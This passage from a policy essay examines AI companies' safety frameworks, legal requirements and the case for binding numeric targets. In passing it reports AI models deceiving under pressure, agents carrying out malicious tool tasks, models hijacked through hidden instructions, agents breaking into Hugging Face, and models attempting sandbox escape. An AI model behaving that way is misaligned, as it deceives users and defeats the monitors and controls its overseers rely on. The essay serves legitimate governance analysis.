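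It is also unclear why the limit is 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The framework focuses on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for them, so nobody can calculate how many answers would be too many.

The second condition is very lenient, since a model that lies under pressure 49% of the time would meet it. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, also objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger it is supposed to help control. xAI reasons that a tendency to deceive may make people more likely to lose control of a model. That may be true, but a model can answer questions honestly and still take dangerous actions.

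xAI soon exceeded even this limit. Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI released it anyway, explaining that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant and that the result therefore raised no serious concerns. The same card acknowledges that people can use it as a general chat model, which is why xAI ran the test at all. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, the framework made no exception for particular uses. The card also omits the model's answer rate on the restricted biology and chemistry queries. It gives a rate of 0.00 on a different set of harmful requests.

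Another model could pass or fail depending on its settings. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. A complete target would have specified which setting counts or required both to pass.

xAI's framework also set no limit for agents, so Grok's worst results did not breach it. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model violated the refusal policy in at most 2% of chat tests, even under attack. But the violation rate was 30% on AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out malicious tasks with software tools. In another test, attackers hijacked the model through hidden instructions in 33% of attempts.

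xAI (2025) kept both numbers when it revised and renamed its framework in December. By the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) had removed them. The company now proceeds only if it judges the risks "acceptable" after allowing for "appropriate safety margins", and its final decision reflects an overall judgement of the evidence. Another coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% might not breach anything.

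xAI has continued to use versions of the test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, issued under the company's newer name, lists one called "MASK-Rectified", and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) corrected its MASK results five days after publication. Outsiders can still read the scores, but there is no longer a published value to compare them with.

### Verbal standards at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

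OpenAI produced some of the most detailed forecasts described earlier by replaying real conversations, but it uses a verbal standard, not a numerical one, for its most serious risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open unprecedented new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model also needs sufficient safeguards during development.

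An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This lets people who know the system well weigh evidence that no single score would capture. But two groups could disagree about whether 90% recall sufficiently minimises the risk without either breaking the rule. OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a provision Rodriguez criticises in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*.

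OpenAI began rewriting this framework in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports one numerical rule, under which OpenAI halts a flagged process if nobody clears the alert within 30 minutes. This is a sensible target for the people who respond to alerts, since staff had let an earlier run continue after one, but it doesn't set how many dangerous runs the monitor must flag.

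Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also leaves the company to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, and SaferAI marked it down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its highest-scoring framework with a version built around regular risk reports and a published roadmap, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

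Some companies now write a separate document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework in December 2025. A company's strictest commitment may therefore not be in the document that regulators enforce.

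### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a testable target. Article 9(8) covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before release, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The provider must therefore set the pass mark before seeing the results, but the Act lets it choose the value.

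Under Article 15, the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must also perform consistently throughout its life. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing performance data after release to judge whether the system still complies. Together, these requirements should reveal some cases where accuracy in real use is lower than the declared figure. However, the provider can't measure accuracy where the correct outcome is unknown. For example, an employer rarely learns how well the applicants its software rejected would have done the job.

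These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the 2026 Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

A general chatbot isn't a high-risk system just because someone might misuse it, so most of the misuse classifiers discussed here fall outside Article 9. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, whose safety chapter requires them to define measurable tiers of risk, leave a safety margin, and use safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. The tiers must refer to a model's capabilities, but the code sets no minimum recall or maximum attack success rate. METR (2025) published a template for companies that want to follow the code, in which each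 company writes its own content under the headings "Risk acceptance determination" and "Mitigation effectiveness". xAI's 2026 framework, which lacks the two numbers, adopts much of the code's vocabulary.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of it. SaferAI's researchers note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries takes a much larger legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" safeguards, because it is easier to tell when the first promise has been broken. A law that punishes broken promises but doesn't require precise ones may therefore encourage companies to remove numerical targets. xAI kept its targets in the first revision of its framework under SB 53, so the law alone can't explain why it later removed them.

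Illinois SB 315 adds audit duties, which could help get companies to follow through, but an auditor who checks a vague framework will have little to test. Audits against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that both xAI and OpenAI cite, have the same limitation because the standard sets requirements for a company's management processes, not for the performance of a particular classifier.

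In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to demonstrate performance under conditions similar to real use and to document how far their results generalise. This is good advice for anyone with a validation score, but NIST deliberately leaves others to set risk tolerances.

| Rule or standard | What it requires | Who chooses the number | Who checks |
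|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Thresholds set before testing, declared accuracy, monitoring after release | Provider | Mostly the provider, supervised by national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Measurable risk tiers and robust safeguards | Developer | EU AI Office, with outside evaluators in some cases |
| California SB 53 | A published framework that the developer follows | Nobody has to | State attorney general |
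| Illinois SB 315 | A process that includes audits | Nobody has to | Auditors |
| NIST framework | Voluntary process | Nobody has to | Nobody |

OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules in the United States, most recently in Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Under its June blueprint, described in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block a release. In September, OpenAI also proposed international technical standards for judging whether safeguards are adequate, and again ruled out a licensing system, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Such standards could make scores comparable, but a failing score would have no legal effect unless a government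 gave it one.

### Safety cases before training runs

A safety case usually supports a decision to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI proposed preparing a safety case before training begins. Starting earlier matters because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, before OpenAI released the models involved.

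The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines. They cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Under the guidelines, developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. A live monitor with "high recall" should alert somebody on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm.

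Unlike xAI's limits, this proposal specifies a definite action when the alarm sounds. But "high recall" isn't yet a testable target, because a monitor that catches 80% of dangerous actions and one that catches 99.9% could both qualify. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practices.

The guidelines also name people who must approve a run, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and ask staff to write down their objections beforehand. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* welcomes the list but argues that an incident should count as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts would make the figures more informative. Holding in 1,000 runs is much better evidence of a sandbox's strength if models tried to escape in 200 of them than if they never tried.

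OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. Teams of its strongest models now continually try to break out of the training environment. These reviews may catch problems that fixed tests miss. In July, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed.

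OpenAI then proposed limits for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before their models crossed agreed capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Tying safeguards to capability thresholds resembles Campos and colleagues' pairing of a risk indicator with a control indicator.

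For the capability side, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens of a passage the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub> as it reads them in order, then

perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity is better. But companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, 2<sup>−500</sup>. If the first divides it into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their perplexities are 4 and about 5.7, although they predicted the passage equally well.

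Developers could correct for this by measuring per character on an agreed text, but other problems would remain. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

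### Whether numeric targets should be binding

A target is binding if a developer may not release or keep running a system that misses it. Supporters of binding targets argue first that a developer should commit itself before it knows the results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing score afterwards. xAI's explanation for its coding model is an example. SaferAI's researchers describe what may be another. xAI's draft framework contained capability thresholds, Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking in July 2025, and the final framework a month later no longer included them. The researchers don't show that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but a binding rule would have required xAI to justify the change to somebody outside the company.

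Outsiders can also use numbers to compare companies and follow one company over time, provided that everyone measures the same way. Grok 4 Fast's two MASK results show how much the procedure can matter. A rule that required a number without a common procedure would produce figures that look comparable but aren't.

A third benefit is that a number can trigger action. xAI's limit didn't, though it let critics identify the breach within weeks. Judgement without a published number sometimes works better. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of deception and of staying within its authorised tasks. This is evidence against the claim that only binding numbers will stop a release. However, outsiders don't know how much better the model would have had to do, or whether OpenAI would have made the same choice if a competitor had been further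 ahead.

Developers may also need to know the requirements in advance. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that a US executive order of June 2026 had in effect created a licensing system for advanced models, and that not even the government knew what a company had to do to pass. An official with no standard to apply has a strong incentive to keep refusing. A published target would give a careful developer a way to get approval and make it harder for officials to favour one company over another.

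The main objection to binding targets is that people learn to meet the target without achieving its purpose, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a model must answer fewer than 5% of the restricted queries in a test but answers 12%. Its developer trains it on thousands of queries written in the same style. The rate on the test falls to 3%, which meets the target, but the rate on queries from a new source falls only to 10%, so the control has barely improved.

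An outside body can make numerical targets harder to game by writing new queries for each test, keeping them secret, and also measuring refusals of harmless queries. This takes money and experts' time, and it won't stop a developer from learning the examiners' habits over several rounds. Removing the numerical targets doesn't prevent gaming either. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* raises the concern that companies could game a written risk report just as easily, and cites Anthropic's separate compliance framework as a sign that companies may write one document for the law and another for real use. Careful wording is less useful for passing a test on hidden cases.

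Others object that a legal threshold would give a guess false authority. A verbal standard also rests on guesswork, as the earlier discussion of risk models showed, but writing a figure into law adds two problems. Legislators may take years to change it, while attackers can find a new jailbreak in an afternoon. And a company that reaches the required 95% may stop there and argue in court that it has done enough. Legislators could address the first problem by requiring a target in law and leaving its value to a technical standard that experts revise often. On the second, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

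The objection with the best evidence is that developers will choose easy tests. xAI set a lenient limit on dishonesty and no limit for agents. Article 9(8) of the EU's AI Act wouldn't prevent this by itself, because the provider chooses both the metric and the threshold. The remedy is to have someone other than the provider choose at least the test and the attackers it represents, just as aviation regulators set the permitted rate of catastrophic failures.

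These arguments support legally requiring companies to deposit a complete target with an outside body before testing, publish the result, and take the stated action if they miss the target. They give much weaker support for requiring the same recall for every product, because the recall a control needs depends on the harm it guards against.
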